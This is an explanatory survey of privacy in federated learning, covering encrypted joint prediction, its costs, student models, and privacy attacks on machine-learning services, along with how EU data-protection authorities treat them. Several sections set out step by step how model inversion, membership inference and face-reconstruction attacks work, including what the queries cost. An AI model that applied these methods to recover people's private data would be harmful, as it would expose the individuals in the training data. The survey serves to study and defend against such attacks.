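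The companies can add shares without exchanging messages until the last step, but they must exchange messages to multiply two secret numbers. If they also split the weights into shares, the product (a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) contains the terms a₁b₂ and a₂b₁, each of which combines one company's share with the other's. Comparisons and exponentials take several rounds of such exchanges, which is why neural networks are much slower than weighted sums.

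With homomorphic encryption, the bank encrypts its subtotal of 6 and sends it to the company. The company adds its own 20 without decrypting anything and returns the encrypted total, which only the bank can decrypt. This works because some codes turn addition into another operation, such as multiplication. If the bank writes 6 as 2⁶, the company can multiply by 2²⁰ and return 2²⁶. Anyone could crack this toy code, so real schemes add a key and random padding. In larger models, the fintech company may instead send its encrypted activations to the bank, which calculates with them. Liu and colleagues note that a third party often handles the encryption and decryption. The companies then have to trust it not to give the bank the key.

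With trusted hardware, both companies send their encrypted values to an enclave, which decrypts the 3 and the 4 internally and sends 26 to the bank. Each company can first check remotely which program the enclave is running (Wei and Liu, 2024, *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems*), so the bank can't secretly install one that saves a copy of the inputs.

Enclaves are the fastest of the three methods, but their safety depends on the chip. *Federated Inference* (Seo, Catak and colleagues, 2026) points out that they are open to side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers data from how a program runs. For example, a decision tree reads different parts of memory for customers with high and low deposits, so an attacker who sees which parts are read may learn which branch the tree took. A weighted sum is safer against this kind of attack because it uses the same operations for every customer.

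| Method | Activations | Model parameters | Scores | Protection fails if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing | hidden | hidden if also shared | released | too many computing parties pool their shares |
| Homomorphic encryption | hidden | hidden if the owner keeps or encrypts them | released | the key holder helps the attacker |
| Trusted hardware | hidden | hidden if loaded in encrypted form | released | someone breaks into or observes the enclave |

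Jin and colleagues divide the work among three servers run by different organisations. Their system remains secure if one server is compromised, but two servers working together could break it.

### What encryption leaves open

Even when all three methods work as designed, the exact result still leaks information, as it did in the credit card example. The bank can subtract its own 6 from the total of 26 and, if it knows the company's weight is 5, work out that the company's feature is 4.

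Jiang and colleagues already allowed for this protection in their attack on scores, suggesting that their trusted coordinator could be an enclave. Private matching of record IDs did not stop the attack either, because it hides only the customers that the two companies don't share.

Wei and Liu compare privacy methods in a table by the leaks they block. Most of the table concerns the updates clients send during training, but one column covers training data that leaks through a finished model's predictions.

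| Method | Blocks leaks to the server during training | Blocks leaks of training data through predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Secure computation | yes | no |
| Homomorphic encryption | yes | no |
| Trusted hardware | yes | no |
| Differential privacy, applied to each training example | yes | yes |

The last column covers only people in the training data. Its three "no" entries also hold for new applicants, because encryption protects a calculation but not its result. The "yes" for differential privacy does not hold for them, because noise added in training protects only the people in the training data.

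The three methods also leave the record ID in the bank's request visible to the company. Oblivious transfer can hide it. This protocol lets the bank fetch one entry from the company's list without the company learning which one, but the company usually has to process the whole list for every request.

### What secure prediction costs

Secure logistic regression takes little computation because it consists mostly of additions. Neural networks are harder, and two studies from 2026 timed them with the same software library, CrypTen.

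Seo and colleagues divided both the model and the input among three computing parties, so that nobody saw either. They first ran the protocol on a laptop with a single party and no network, and predictions took roughly 50 to 200 times as long as ordinary ones. They then placed the three parties on small cloud machines in different locations and timed how long two standard neural networks, the small LeNet and the larger ResNet-18, took to classify one image.

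| Location of the three parties | LeNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Same zone in Stockholm | 0.31 s | 6.2 s |
| Different zones in Stockholm | 0.59 s | 7.1 s |
| London, Paris and Stockholm | 9.1 s | 43.9 s |
| Seoul and Stockholm | 72.7 s | 309.9 s |
| South Africa, Sweden and South Korea | 83.6 s | 366.0 s |

The machines had only two virtual processors and 1 GB of memory. Better hardware would shorten the times in Stockholm, but it would help little over longer distances, where the parties spend most of the time waiting for messages. Combining the predictions of three models instead of using one tripled the time.

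Fenaux, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Private Vertical Federated Inference for Time-Series*, studied a case closer to the bank's. Three banks want to detect fraud together among customers who hold a card from each, but each bank sees only the transactions on its own card. The data were synthetic, with 1,000 customers and up to 1,534 transactions each. The model was a transformer, which compares every transaction with every other, so the longest history requires more than two million comparisons per layer.

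With the whole calculation encrypted, checking one customer took 13,880 seconds, almost four hours, on a fast local network with the smallest model. Checking every customer would have taken more than 150 days. In a second setup, each bank ran its own part of the model unencrypted, and only the final part, which combines the banks' activations, used secure computation. The table shows the results for 64 customers at a time. The local network had a delay of 1 millisecond and a speed of 1 gigabit per second, and the long-distance one had 40 milliseconds and 100 megabits per second.

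| Activations per bank | Local network | Long-distance network | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.45 s | 3.2 s | 6 MB |
| 256 | 0.54 s | 3.1 s | 30 MB |
| 1,024 | 1.8 s | 14.9 s | 181 MB |
| 4,096 | 15.1 s | 139.4 s | 1,732 MB |

For the largest model, with 86 million parameters, sending 1,732 MB over the slower line takes about 139 seconds, which is almost all of the total time. For the smallest, the delay comes mainly from the 32 rounds of messages, so a smaller model would not be much faster. Three seconds is acceptable for a loan application but probably too slow for a card payment at a till, which would need computing parties that are close together.

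The version with only the final part encrypted was also less accurate, classifying 74.2% of cases correctly compared with 86.9% for the fully encrypted model. The drop occurs because each bank's part of the faster version compares only that bank's own transactions and therefore misses patterns that span cards, not because of the encryption.

Fenaux and colleagues propose speeding up the final part by splitting it again. Each bank sends a few activations through secure computation and the rest unencrypted. A prediction for 64 customers then takes about 3.1 seconds over the long-distance network whatever the model's size, and the largest model needs 19 MB instead of 1,732 MB. It was also slightly more accurate, at 76.7%. But in the largest model, each bank protects 128 activations and sends the other 3,072 (96%) unencrypted.

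To make the open activations safe, they trained the banks' layers against a classifier that predicted which bank had sent them. For the smallest model, the classifier was right 31.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance, and they take this as a sign that the open activations reveal nothing about the sender's data. The test is too weak to support that, because they had divided each customer's transactions among the three banks at random. The banks therefore held the same kind of data, and the classifier would have had little to distinguish them by even if a bank had sent its transactions unaltered. The test also doesn't measure whether someone could reconstruct the transactions, which is the threat that matters here.

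Cryptographers are also making the protocols themselves more efficient. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) describes a method that packs several values into each share. The method cut the total data sent by a factor of 1.4 to 6.8 compared with an earlier protocol on the image network AlexNet. The reduction grows with the number of parties, so two companies would gain little.

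Another approach is to design the model around the encryption. *Operator-Theoretic Framework for Gradient-Free Federated Learning* (2025) presents a classifier that scores each class and picks the one with the lowest score. With Q clients and C classes, the encrypted part of a prediction needs Q × C operations that find a minimum and C that test for equality. With two companies as the clients and 11 classes, that would be 22 minimum operations and 11 equality tests. The paper's benchmarks, run on an ordinary desktop computer, suggest that these operations are practical. However, they time each operation separately rather than a complete prediction, and they don't apply to ordinary neural networks, which need far more operations.

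### Keeping the weights secret

The fintech company can also hide its weights from the bank. In the toy example, the bank would still learn that the company's contribution is 20, but it couldn't tell whether that was 5 × 4 or 2 × 10. This prevents the exact calculation, the elimination of decision-tree paths and any search that needs a copy of the joint model.

Jiang and colleagues used shadow models to show that the bank can get around this for small models if it knows the hidden features of a few customers. In the toy example, if the bank knows that one employee with a contribution of 20 has a feature of 4, it can work out the weight and then everyone else's feature. They also warn that the bank might use the scores it collects to steal the company's model, but they leave this to future work.

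Secrecy has a price for the bank, because it can't check a calculation that it can't see. A dishonest company could change its data or its part of the model, and Huang and colleagues found that existing detection methods did little better than guessing at spotting this. They propose an audit that lets the bank check the company's work without seeing its weights or data:

1. Before the service starts, the companies test the model and record its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. They also store hashes of the data.
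2. During the service, the company answers requests on its usual fast hardware.
3. An enclave on the company's side repeats a random sample of the predictions, after checking that the model and data match their hashes. To save time, it passes part of the calculation to the coordinator.
4. The bank compares the two sets of results.

If the company tampers with more than 5.4% of predictions, the bank will notice with a probability of 99.99%, because the chance that 166 random checks all miss is 0.946¹⁶⁶, or about 1 in 10,000. The audit added 0.56% to the running time. Since the coordinator sees some intermediate values, Huang and colleagues also trained the model to put less private information into them, which reduced leakage by 72.9% on average and lowered accuracy by 0.51%.

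The audit is much weaker against rare tampering. A company that alters one prediction in a thousand would escape 166 random checks about 85% of the time, so it could still change a particular applicant's prediction to the bank's disadvantage. A matching hash proves that a record has not changed since the company stored it, but not that the record was correct.

The bank's need to explain its decisions is harder to meet. Luo and colleagues assumed that the bank would have the weights partly because it needs to interpret its decisions. Without the weights, the bank can tell a refused applicant that the partner's data lowered the score, but not whether the cause was deposits or shopping habits. The partner could supply the reason, but telling the bank that the deposits were too low reveals something about them, and a more useful explanation would reveal more.

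### Models that predict without the partner

The bank avoids all of this overhead if it can predict without the partner. Bourgerie and colleagues distinguish methods that train a model for joint prediction from methods that train jointly to produce a model each party can run alone.

In one version of the latter, the partner's features serve only as a teacher:

1. The two companies train a joint model on the past applicants they share.
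2. The joint model scores those applicants. Someone whom the records show as refused might get an approval score of 0.33.
3. The bank trains a second model, the student, which reads only age and income. It learns to reproduce the 0.33, not the bare fact of the refusal.
4. The bank uses the student for new applicants, including people the fintech company has never heard of.

A score of 0.33 is more informative than the label "refused", because it shows that the case was fairly close. But suppose that ten past applicants were all 25 with an income of 2,000. Five had large deposits and got 0.9 from the joint model, and the other five got 0.3. The student has the same inputs for all ten, so the best it can do is score them all 0.6. If the joint model's scores are accurate, about six of the ten were approved, and the bank could have arrived at 0.6 from its own records. The teacher's scores can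 therefore reduce the number of examples the bank needs, but they can't supply the missing information about a new applicant.

*Vertical Federated Learning with Missing Features During Training and Inference* (Valdeira, Wang and Chi, 2024) compared several arrangements, with each dataset's features divided among four parties. The table shows results when every party's data were available. Figures are accuracy in per cent for activity recognition and photographs, and F1 scores out of 100 for credit default and deaths in intensive care.

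| Data | Own features only | Student | Vote | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity recognition | 82.3 | 82.5 | 90.9 | 91.6 |
| Credit card default | 37.7 | 37.7 | 42.1 | 45.7 |
| Deaths in intensive care | 74.9 | – | 84.2 | 91.6 |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 76.1 | – | 86.4 | 89.7 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 50.3 | – | 62.1 | 64.7 |

Predicting alone lowered scores by 8 to 17 points. The student, trained with VFedTrans, did no better than a model trained on the party's own features, despite needing three stages of training. It did slightly better on the credit data when some training data were missing (39.5 against 37.6), but the credit results vary by several points between runs. Each party held only a quarter of the features, or a quarter of each photograph, so a bank that already has most of the useful columns would lose less by predicting alone.

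The vote did much better. Each party shares only its own prediction, which reveals far less than a set of activations, and the majority wins. This recovered more than half of the joint model's advantage on every dataset. However, each party needs labels to train its own classifier, and in the credit card example only the bank has them. With two companies, there would also be no majority when they disagreed.

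Valdeira and colleagues' own method, LASER-VFL, produces a model that works with whichever parties are available. Each party has its own first layers and its own final part, which takes as input the average of the activations it receives. If the bank's activations are (2, 4) and the fintech company's are (6, 0), the input is (4, 2). If the company is absent, the input is (2, 4). Each party trains repeatedly with randomly chosen groups of partners, so the same final part learns to work with all of them.

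With all four parties present, LASER-VFL was more accurate than the ordinary joint model on every dataset, scoring 94.2% against 91.6% on activity recognition. Valdeira and colleagues think that training with missing parties stops the model from relying too heavily on any one party. When each party was missing half the time, accuracy on activity recognition fell to 89.0% for LASER-VFL and to 16.0% for the ordinary joint model, which had to guess whenever a party was absent.

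The 89.0% mostly reflects predictions made with help, so it is not the accuracy of a bank working alone. With three possible partners, each present half the time, a party has no help in only one case out of eight. In the other cases it receives activations, which the parties send to each other without encryption. LASER-VFL therefore makes predictions more reliable, but it makes them private only when a party chooses not to ask for help. A bank might use it to handle clear cases alone and request help with borderline applicants, but the company would then learn from the requests which applicants were borderline.

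### What a local model keeps from the partner's data

With a student model, new applicants' data stays at the bank, but training the student can expose past applicants. In the simplest version, the bank receives the joint model's score for every past applicant it uses as an example. If the bank also knows the joint model's weights, it can use the same attacks on those scores as on any others. The companies can prevent this by training the student under secure computation, so the bank receives only the finished student.

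The student's parameters may still reflect the partner's data, and how much they do depends on how much the student gained from its teacher. Any clear improvement over a model trained on the bank's records alone came from the partner's columns. The results on the activity and credit data suggest that the student often ends up the same as the bank-only model, in which case it contains little that the bank didn't already have.

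Some of what the bank learns from a student model is about groups rather than individuals. A student that uses only age and income gives the same score to everyone who shares them, so the bank can't use it to learn that a particular 25-year-old has unusually large deposits. The bank might learn that 25-year-olds with that income tend to have more savings than it thought. Varasteh's attack on people the bank has never asked about starts from an estimate of their missing scores, which a student can provide. But the resulting guess about someone's deposits would be no more specific than their age and income allow.

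Individual facts are at risk if the student memorises its examples. Suppose the shared data contain only one 97-year-old with an income of 40,000, and the joint model gave this person a score of 0.9 because of very large deposits. A flexible student may reproduce that score almost exactly. Anyone with a copy of the student could then enter that age and income and get a score that depends on one person's deposits. Valdeira and colleagues compared the accuracy of local models but didn't measure memorisation, so their results don't show how often this happens.

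## Attacks carried out on commercial prediction services

A bank that predicts alone, with a student model or its own copy of a horizontally trained one, doesn't reveal new applicants' data to a partner. But the model can still leak information about the people in its training data to anyone who can use it. Two studies showed this using companies that sell machine learning as a service. A customer uploads a table of data, and the service trains a model on it. The customer, or anyone the customer admits, can then pay to send records and get predictions back.

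### Survey answers from a decision tree

*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes attacks on decision trees from BigML, a service with a marketplace for trained models. Owners could publish a tree as a black box or as a white box that others could download.

The trees were trained on data from two surveys. The news site FiveThirtyEight asked 553 Americans how they like their steak and whether they had ever cheated on a partner. The General Social Survey asked people how happy their marriages were and whether they had watched an X-rated film in the past year. The attacker knows most of a respondent's answers, including the one the tree predicts, and tries to infer the sensitive answer about cheating or X-rated films.

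The black-box attack adapts one from 2014, which targeted genetic markers in a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin:

1. The attacker fills in the missing answer with "yes", queries the tree, and then does the same with "no".
2. It compares each prediction with the respondent's real outcome, using BigML's published table of how often the tree mistakes one class for another.
3. It weights both options by how common each answer is in the whole survey and picks the likelier one.

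The white-box attack also uses the number of training respondents who followed each path through the tree. BigML included these counts in the download. Suppose only two paths fit what the attacker knows about someone, and nine respondents took the "yes" path while one took the "no" path. "Yes" is then the better guess, even if most people in the survey answered "no".

The table gives the precision (the share of "yes" guesses that were right) and the recall (the share of real "yes" answers that the attack found). The last row shows a tree trained on the original data to predict the sensitive answer directly.

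| Method | Steak survey: precision | Steak survey: recall | Marriage survey: precision | Marriage survey: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box attack | 85.7% | 21.1% | 38.8% | 1.0% |
| White-box attack | 100% | 21.1% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Tree trained on the answer itself | 100% | 98.6% | 61.5% | 2.3% |

The white-box attack's perfect precision is based on few guesses. After dropping incomplete responses, the steak survey had 332 people, of whom about 57 admitted to cheating. The white-box attack identified 12 of them. The black-box attack also identified 12 but wrongly accused two other people. In the marriage survey, the white-box attack identified only about 20 people out of roughly 3,000.

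Some of the attack's success might come from ordinary statistics. If people who like rare steak cheat more often, anyone can use that fact to guess who cheats, even among people who never took the survey. Fredrikson and colleagues tested this by training trees on half of the respondents and attacking both halves. On the steak survey, the white-box attack's recall was 371 times as high for people in the training half as for the others, so the attack depended mainly on traces of individual records in the trees.

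They also found a defence for this tree, which was to make the training algorithm put the sensitive question first. The attack was then only one percentage point more accurate than always guessing "no", and the tree's own predictions were at their most accurate.

### Faces from confidence scores

For their second attack, Fredrikson and colleagues trained their own face-recognition models, because commercial services commonly return a confidence score with each name. The data were ten photographs each of 40 people, seven of them for training. The attacker knows a person's name and wants a picture of their face:

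1. It starts with a blank image and reads the model's score for that name.
2. It calculates how each of the 10,304 pixels would have to change to raise the score, and changes them slightly.
3. It repeats this up to 5,000 times, and stops early if the score is high enough or has stopped improving.

Jiang and colleagues later used a similar search on joint predictions, but their attacker tried to match a score it had received, whereas this one seeks the highest possible score.

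Online workers then tried to match each reconstruction to one of five photographs, or to say that the person was not among them. For the simplest model, a softmax regression, they were right 75% of the time, compared with just under 20% for guessing. When the person was among the five, they picked the right face in up to 87% of cases. Reconstructions from two neural networks were blurrier and harder to match.

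The attack produces a typical image of a class, and in this case each class was one person. When other researchers inverted a model that sorts photographs into ten kinds of object, nobody could recognise the resulting images.

An attacker without the model's weights has to estimate the effect of each pixel by querying the model, which takes about 20,600 queries per step. The attack worked on the simplest model, but Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that it would take 50 to 80 days on each neural network. Rounding the scores to the nearest 0.05 made the reconstructed face unrecognisable, though they did not test an attacker who adapts to the rounding.

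### Members of a training set

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, studied whether someone with a complete record could tell if a model was trained on it. This can reveal sensitive information, such as a patient's diagnosis if a hospital trained the model only on patients with a certain disease.

Models are often more confident about records they trained on. An attacker can't know in advance what that looks like for a particular model, so Shokri and colleagues introduced shadow models to find out:

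1. The attacker collects records similar to the target's training data and uses the same commercial service to train several shadow models on them.
2. It queries each shadow model with records from its training set and the same number of other records, and labels the resulting scores "in" or "out".
3. It trains an attack model for each class to tell "in" from "out".
4. It queries the target model with the record in question and gives the scores to the attack model.

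The researchers tested the attack on models they had trained through Google's Prediction API and Amazon's machine-learning service. The table shows the results for Google. Half of the tested records were members of the training set, so random guessing would give 50% precision.

| Data | Classes | Model's accuracy on training data | Model's accuracy on new data | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
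| Shopping histories | 100 | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Shopping histories | 10 | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| Shopping histories | 2 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Places visited in Bangkok | 30 | 100% | 67.3% | 67.8% |
| Texas hospital stays | 100 | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 98.4% | 92.8% | 51.7% |
| Census records | 2 | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |

The attack did best on models with many classes and a large gap between training and test accuracy, a sign of overfitting. It would probably have done poorly against an approve-or-refuse model like the one in the credit card example. Overfitting was not the only cause of leakage. Amazon's models for the 100-class shopping data had larger gaps than Google's but leaked less. The attack's median precision against Amazon's models was 74% in the default configuration and 84% in another.

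Testing equal numbers of members and non-members makes the attack look more precise than it would be on the whole dataset. Google's shopping model was trained on 10,000 of the 197,324 shoppers in the data. If the attacker had tested all of them with the same error rates, it would have correctly flagged about 9,900 members and wrongly flagged about 12,900 non-members.

Shokri and colleagues also attacked the Google model without any data similar to its training set, by searching for made-up records that the model classified confidently. The attack had a precision of 90%, which they describe as accuracy, and it missed 47% of the training set members.

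On models the researchers trained, rounding scores to one decimal lowered the membership attack's accuracy only from 92% to 89% on the shopping data. Releasing just the label lowered it to 66%, still above chance. Rounding worked much better against the face attack, which relies on tiny changes in the score, whereas a membership attack depends mainly on how confident the model is. A bank and a fintech company that round their scores to protect new applicants may therefore do little to protect past ones.

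Regularisation, which discourages large weights during training, worked better. At a moderate setting, the attack's accuracy fell to 77%, while the model's accuracy on new shoppers rose from 66% to 72%. A stronger setting reduced the attack's accuracy to 53%, but also reduced the model's to 63%.

### What a live service adds to a test

Researchers who choose their own model in a laboratory could easily pick one that leaks. In Shokri and colleagues' tests, Google chose the model and hid all the details, and Amazon let customers adjust only a few settings. The results therefore show how much an ordinary customer's model would have leaked, and that an attacker could succeed without knowing the type of model. Fredrikson and colleagues also showed that a real interface can expose details, such as BigML's path counts, that a researcher might not think to include in a simulation.

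Services also charge for queries and limit how fast users can send them. *From Head to Tail* (2025) gives a price of at least $0.001 per call for commercial face recognition. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) lists the rate limits of several services, including a default of 10 calls per second for paying users of Microsoft's Azure Face. The table applies these figures to the two founding studies and leaves out the cost of training shadow models.

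| Black-box attack | Queries | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One survey answer | 2–4 | under 1 cent | under 1 second |
| Made-up records for shadow models | 4.7 million | $4,700 | 5 days |
| One face, simplest model | about 115,000 | $115 | 3 hours |
| One face, two-layer neural network | about 64 million | $64,000 | 74 days |

These limits would have stopped some of the attacks in 2015, but they offer weaker protection now. *From Head to Tail* reduced the number of queries needed to reconstruct one person from 120,000 to 3,500, which would cost $3.50. It also points out that a provider can easily spot and block large numbers of similar requests.

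Neither founding study shows that the attacks harmed anyone. Researchers need to know the right answers to check an attack, so they use public data or models they trained themselves. Fredrikson and colleagues also ran the attacks on downloaded copies of the trees to avoid burdening BigML's servers, so the provider had no chance to notice them. Two studies of a few services can't show how many deployed models leak, especially now that both are about a decade old.

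### Deployed systems in 2025 and 2026

Many newer studies copy the conditions of commercial services. *XposedMIA* (2026) assumes a service like those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft that returns only the predicted label and an explanation of it. The service also limits each user's queries and blocks series of near-identical ones. The attacker uses the explanations to infer whether a particular record was in the training data. If a bank has to give refused applicants a reason, that reason may therefore leak information even if the bank keeps the score secret.

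*Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) attacks face-login systems built on Amazon Rekognition for at most $100. The attacker buys access to the service the target uses, much as Shokri and colleagues did, but to impersonate users rather than to learn about the training data. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) describes how to rebuild a person's face from similarity scores alone, such as an online profile check might return.

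*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) tests whether an attacker can tell if a document was in the training data of commercial language models that return only text. The attacker gives the model the beginning of the document, collects many continuations and measures how much of the rest of the document appears in them. Collecting more continuations made the attack more accurate. The attack was less accurate on newer models such as GPT-4o than on older ones.

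Attackers may also need less skill than before. *AttackPilot* (2025) uses AI agents to carry out membership inference and three other attacks on machine-learning services without human direction.

A client in horizontal federated learning can query its own copy of the model for free, but access to the weights may give it little further advantage. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that the best test of whether a record was in the training data relies mainly on the model's loss, a measure of its error on that record, so black-box attacks work nearly as well as white-box ones. The two banks that trained a model together could each use such a test to look for the other's customers. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Attacks*, describe a similar risk, in which a retailer could use a competitor's model to find out which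 customers they share.

There is much less evidence about vertical federated learning. No published study appears to have tested the attacks on joint predictions against industrial software or a working partnership between companies.

### Why a real attack might go unnoticed

There also appears to be no public report of such an attack on a real joint-prediction system. Reports of stolen financial data describe more ordinary breaches. For instance, *South Korea Probes Suspected AI Role in Bank Breaches* (Abdullahi, 2026) covers exposed loan systems and leaked customer data.

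The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that they don't happen, because an honest-but-curious bank would leave almost no trace, and no stolen database would turn up for sale. If the bank offered an applicant a smaller loan because it had worked out their deposits, the applicant would have no way of knowing why. Huang and colleagues found that even active tampering is hard to detect.

The attacks may also be rare because banks have little reason to use them. A lender can often ask for bank statements or buy a credit report, which gives it better figures without breaking a contract. Membership inference has a similar drawback for criminals, who need a person's complete record before they can test whether the model was trained on it.

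### How European authorities treat these attacks

Regulators have drawn on the founding studies even though no victim is known. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, answered a request from Ireland's authority about when a model counts as anonymous. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, doesn't apply to running an anonymous model. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) cites both founding studies and rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous.

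The opinion sets two conditions. The likelihood of extracting training data about a person directly from the model must be "insignificant", and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities have to consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, including the cost, time and available technology, so the $3.50 reconstruction is more relevant than the $64,000 one.

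The conditions apply to every person in the data, so a low average attack success rate isn't enough to meet them. Shokri and colleagues' attack on the hospital model had an overall precision of about 66%, but its precision exceeded 85% for more than 20 of the 100 medical procedures.

The EDPB expects stricter testing for a public model than for one that only employees can use. It lists membership inference and model inversion among the attacks to test, and warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tried. It also distinguishes between measures that protect the model itself, such as differential privacy in training, and filters on its output, which don't help against someone with direct access. In horizontal federated learning, every client has direct access, so the two banks couldn't rely on rounding scores to make their shared model anonymous. If an authority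 can't confirm from the owner's documents that the protection works, it can find that the owner has broken the GDPR's accountability rule.

In June 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own data-protection authority, and Spain's national agency, the AEPD, applied this approach to federated learning. Their briefing calls for a case-by-case assessment of both the finished model and the local models that clients exchange during training. It says local models are more likely to reveal their training data. It recommends secure computation, trusted hardware and differential privacy, but warns that none of these is sufficient alone. The briefing is a factual description, not an official EDPS policy position.

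The briefing defines vertical federated learning and illustrates it with two tables about the same people. Its risk analysis covers training updates and finished models but leaves out the activations and scores that companies exchange to make a joint prediction. The EDPB's test for anonymity doesn't cover new applicants either, because it concerns the people whose data trained the model.

The GDPR still covers new applicants, because it protects any information about an identifiable person. The EDPB counts inaccurate, statistically inferred information about people in the training data as personal data. By the same reasoning, if the bank used a score to estimate a named applicant's deposits, the estimate would be personal data even if it were wrong by thousands, and the bank would need a legal basis for making it.

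## Experiments that reconstruct training data from a finished classifier

Suppose two companies share an office building and want one face-recognition system for its doors, but neither will hand over its employees' photographs. They use horizontal federated learning to train a classifier with one class per employee. Each company can then run the finished model on its own door cameras. But the model also recognises the other company's employees, so each company may be able to reconstruct the other's faces from its copy.

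Wei and Liu list both clients and the server as possible attackers of a finished model. A client computes the scores itself, so any protection has to be in the parameters before the server sends them out.

The experiments in this section used centrally trained classifiers, but a client's copy of a federated model gives an attacker the same access. Averaging the clients' updates probably protects less than usual here, because each employee's photographs all come from one company and carry the same label.

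### Searching among realistic faces

The 2015 attack on face recognition adjusted the pixels of a blank image until the classifier gave a high score to a chosen name. In *SoK*, a review of ten reconstruction attacks, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) show images made this way that look like random noise, although a second classifier assigns them to the intended class with more than 90% confidence.

Newer attacks, like the face-generator attacks on activations, search over the list of numbers that a generator turns into a face. Most recent studies use the Plug & Play Attack (PPA), which works as follows:

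1. The attacker downloads a generator. The public photographs behind it don't need to show any of the people in the private training data.
2. It generates about 5,000 random faces, runs the classifier on them, and keeps those with the highest scores for the target person.
3. It calculates how to change each face's list of numbers to raise the score, changes the numbers slightly, and repeats. It also transforms the image at random along the way, so that the score can't depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.
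4. It transforms the finished images again and keeps those that still score highly.

Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, write the goal of the third step as a formula. In a simplified form, the attacker looks for

z* = argmin_z [ −log P_c(G(z)) + λR(z) ].

z is the list of numbers, G(z) is the face the generator produces from it, and P_c is the classifier's score for the target person c. The first term is 4.6 when the score is 0.01 and 0.1 when it is 0.9, so a smaller value means the classifier is more confident. R penalizes lists that produce unrealistic faces, λ sets the weight of that penalty, and z* is the list that gives the smallest total.

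The logarithm's gradient with respect to the classifier's logit for the target is proportional to 1 − P_c, which falls from 0.5 at a score of 0.5 to 0.01 at a score of 0.99. The search therefore almost stops once the classifier is confident, even if the face is still wrong, and this weakness matters later for the defences. To avoid it, PPA uses the Poincaré loss instead.

Later attacks changed the generator. PPDG retrains it on the first round of reconstructions. IF-GMI adjusts the generator's internal layers as well as its input, much like the progressive feature optimisation that Qiu and colleagues used on activations.

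### Attacks with scores or labels only

An attacker who sees only scores needs many queries. *From Head to Tail* reduces the number by first building a shadow model. The attacker sends 2,500 generated faces to the target classifier and uses the scores to retrain the last layers of a face-recognition model from the internet. The attacker then runs a white-box attack on this shadow model, which needs no queries to the target, and uses 1,000 more queries to improve the result against the real classifier.

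Building the copy is hard because the generated faces resemble some people much more than others. One classifier was trained to recognize 8,631 people, and 65.9% of them had no match among 20,000 generated faces. The method therefore gives extra weight to people who rarely appear among the classifier's top ten predictions.

The table shows the results of attacks on that classifier using a generator trained on Flickr photographs. An attack succeeds if a separate classifier, trained on the same people, identifies the reconstructed image as the target.

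| Attack | Access | Queries for 1 person | Queries for 10 people | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | white-box | 24,000 | 195,000 | 98.0% |
| Mirror | white-box | 120,000 | 300,000 | 81.6% |
| Mirror | scores | 120,000 | 300,000 | 44.9% |
| RLB-MI | scores | 80,000 | 800,000 | 63.3% |
| *From Head to Tail* | scores | 3,500 | 12,500 | 68.7–74.2% |

The success rates are all close to multiples of 1/49 or averages of such multiples, so each was probably measured on 49 people. Other classifiers were harder to attack. Against one that distinguished 10,575 people, PPA's success rate was 59.2% and the new method's ranged from 38.4% to 58.5%, depending on the shadow model.

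Four training-time defences widened the gap between attackers who can only query a classifier and those who hold the model. Against the protected classifiers, the new query-only method succeeded in 6% to 31% of cases, and PPA, which uses the model itself, succeeded in 35% to 94%. A defence that stops customers of a service may therefore do little against a client that holds the model.

An attacker who sees only labels can't tell whether one face is a slightly better match than another. *PPO-MI* (2025) describes BREP-MI, which works around this by using the labels of nearby faces to estimate the direction towards the target. The attacker starts with a face that the classifier already labels as the target, tries faces on a sphere around it, and moves away from those with a different label. If they all have the target's label, the attacker enlarges the sphere. These steps move the face towards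 the middle of the target's region, where it should be most typical.

This takes far more queries, in the millions according to *From Head to Tail*, and it can't begin until the classifier labels a generated face as the target person. Even with 40,000 generated faces, more than half of the 8,631 people had no face labeled as them.

Score-based and label-based attacks both need the output to change when the input changes slightly. *Robust Privacy* (2026) proposes to hide these changes by releasing the same prediction for all inputs close to the one submitted. That might protect a prediction service, but not a model that clients run themselves.

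### A typical picture, a person or a record

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes inversion attacks by whether they target single samples, classes or distributions, and most target classes.

The least specific reconstruction is a typical picture of a class. The two banks that trained an approve-or-refuse model would get at most a typical approved applicant, which tells them little about any individual. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025) points out that a typical picture can still be sensitive, for example if it shows signs of a rare disease that few patients in the training data had.

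In the door system, as in the 2015 study, a typical picture shows one recognisable person. The attacker gets a new picture of an employee, perhaps with a different pose and background from any photograph in the training data. If the two companies label their classes with numbers and keep the names private, the attacker doesn't learn the employee's name directly, but may be able to find it from a good likeness.

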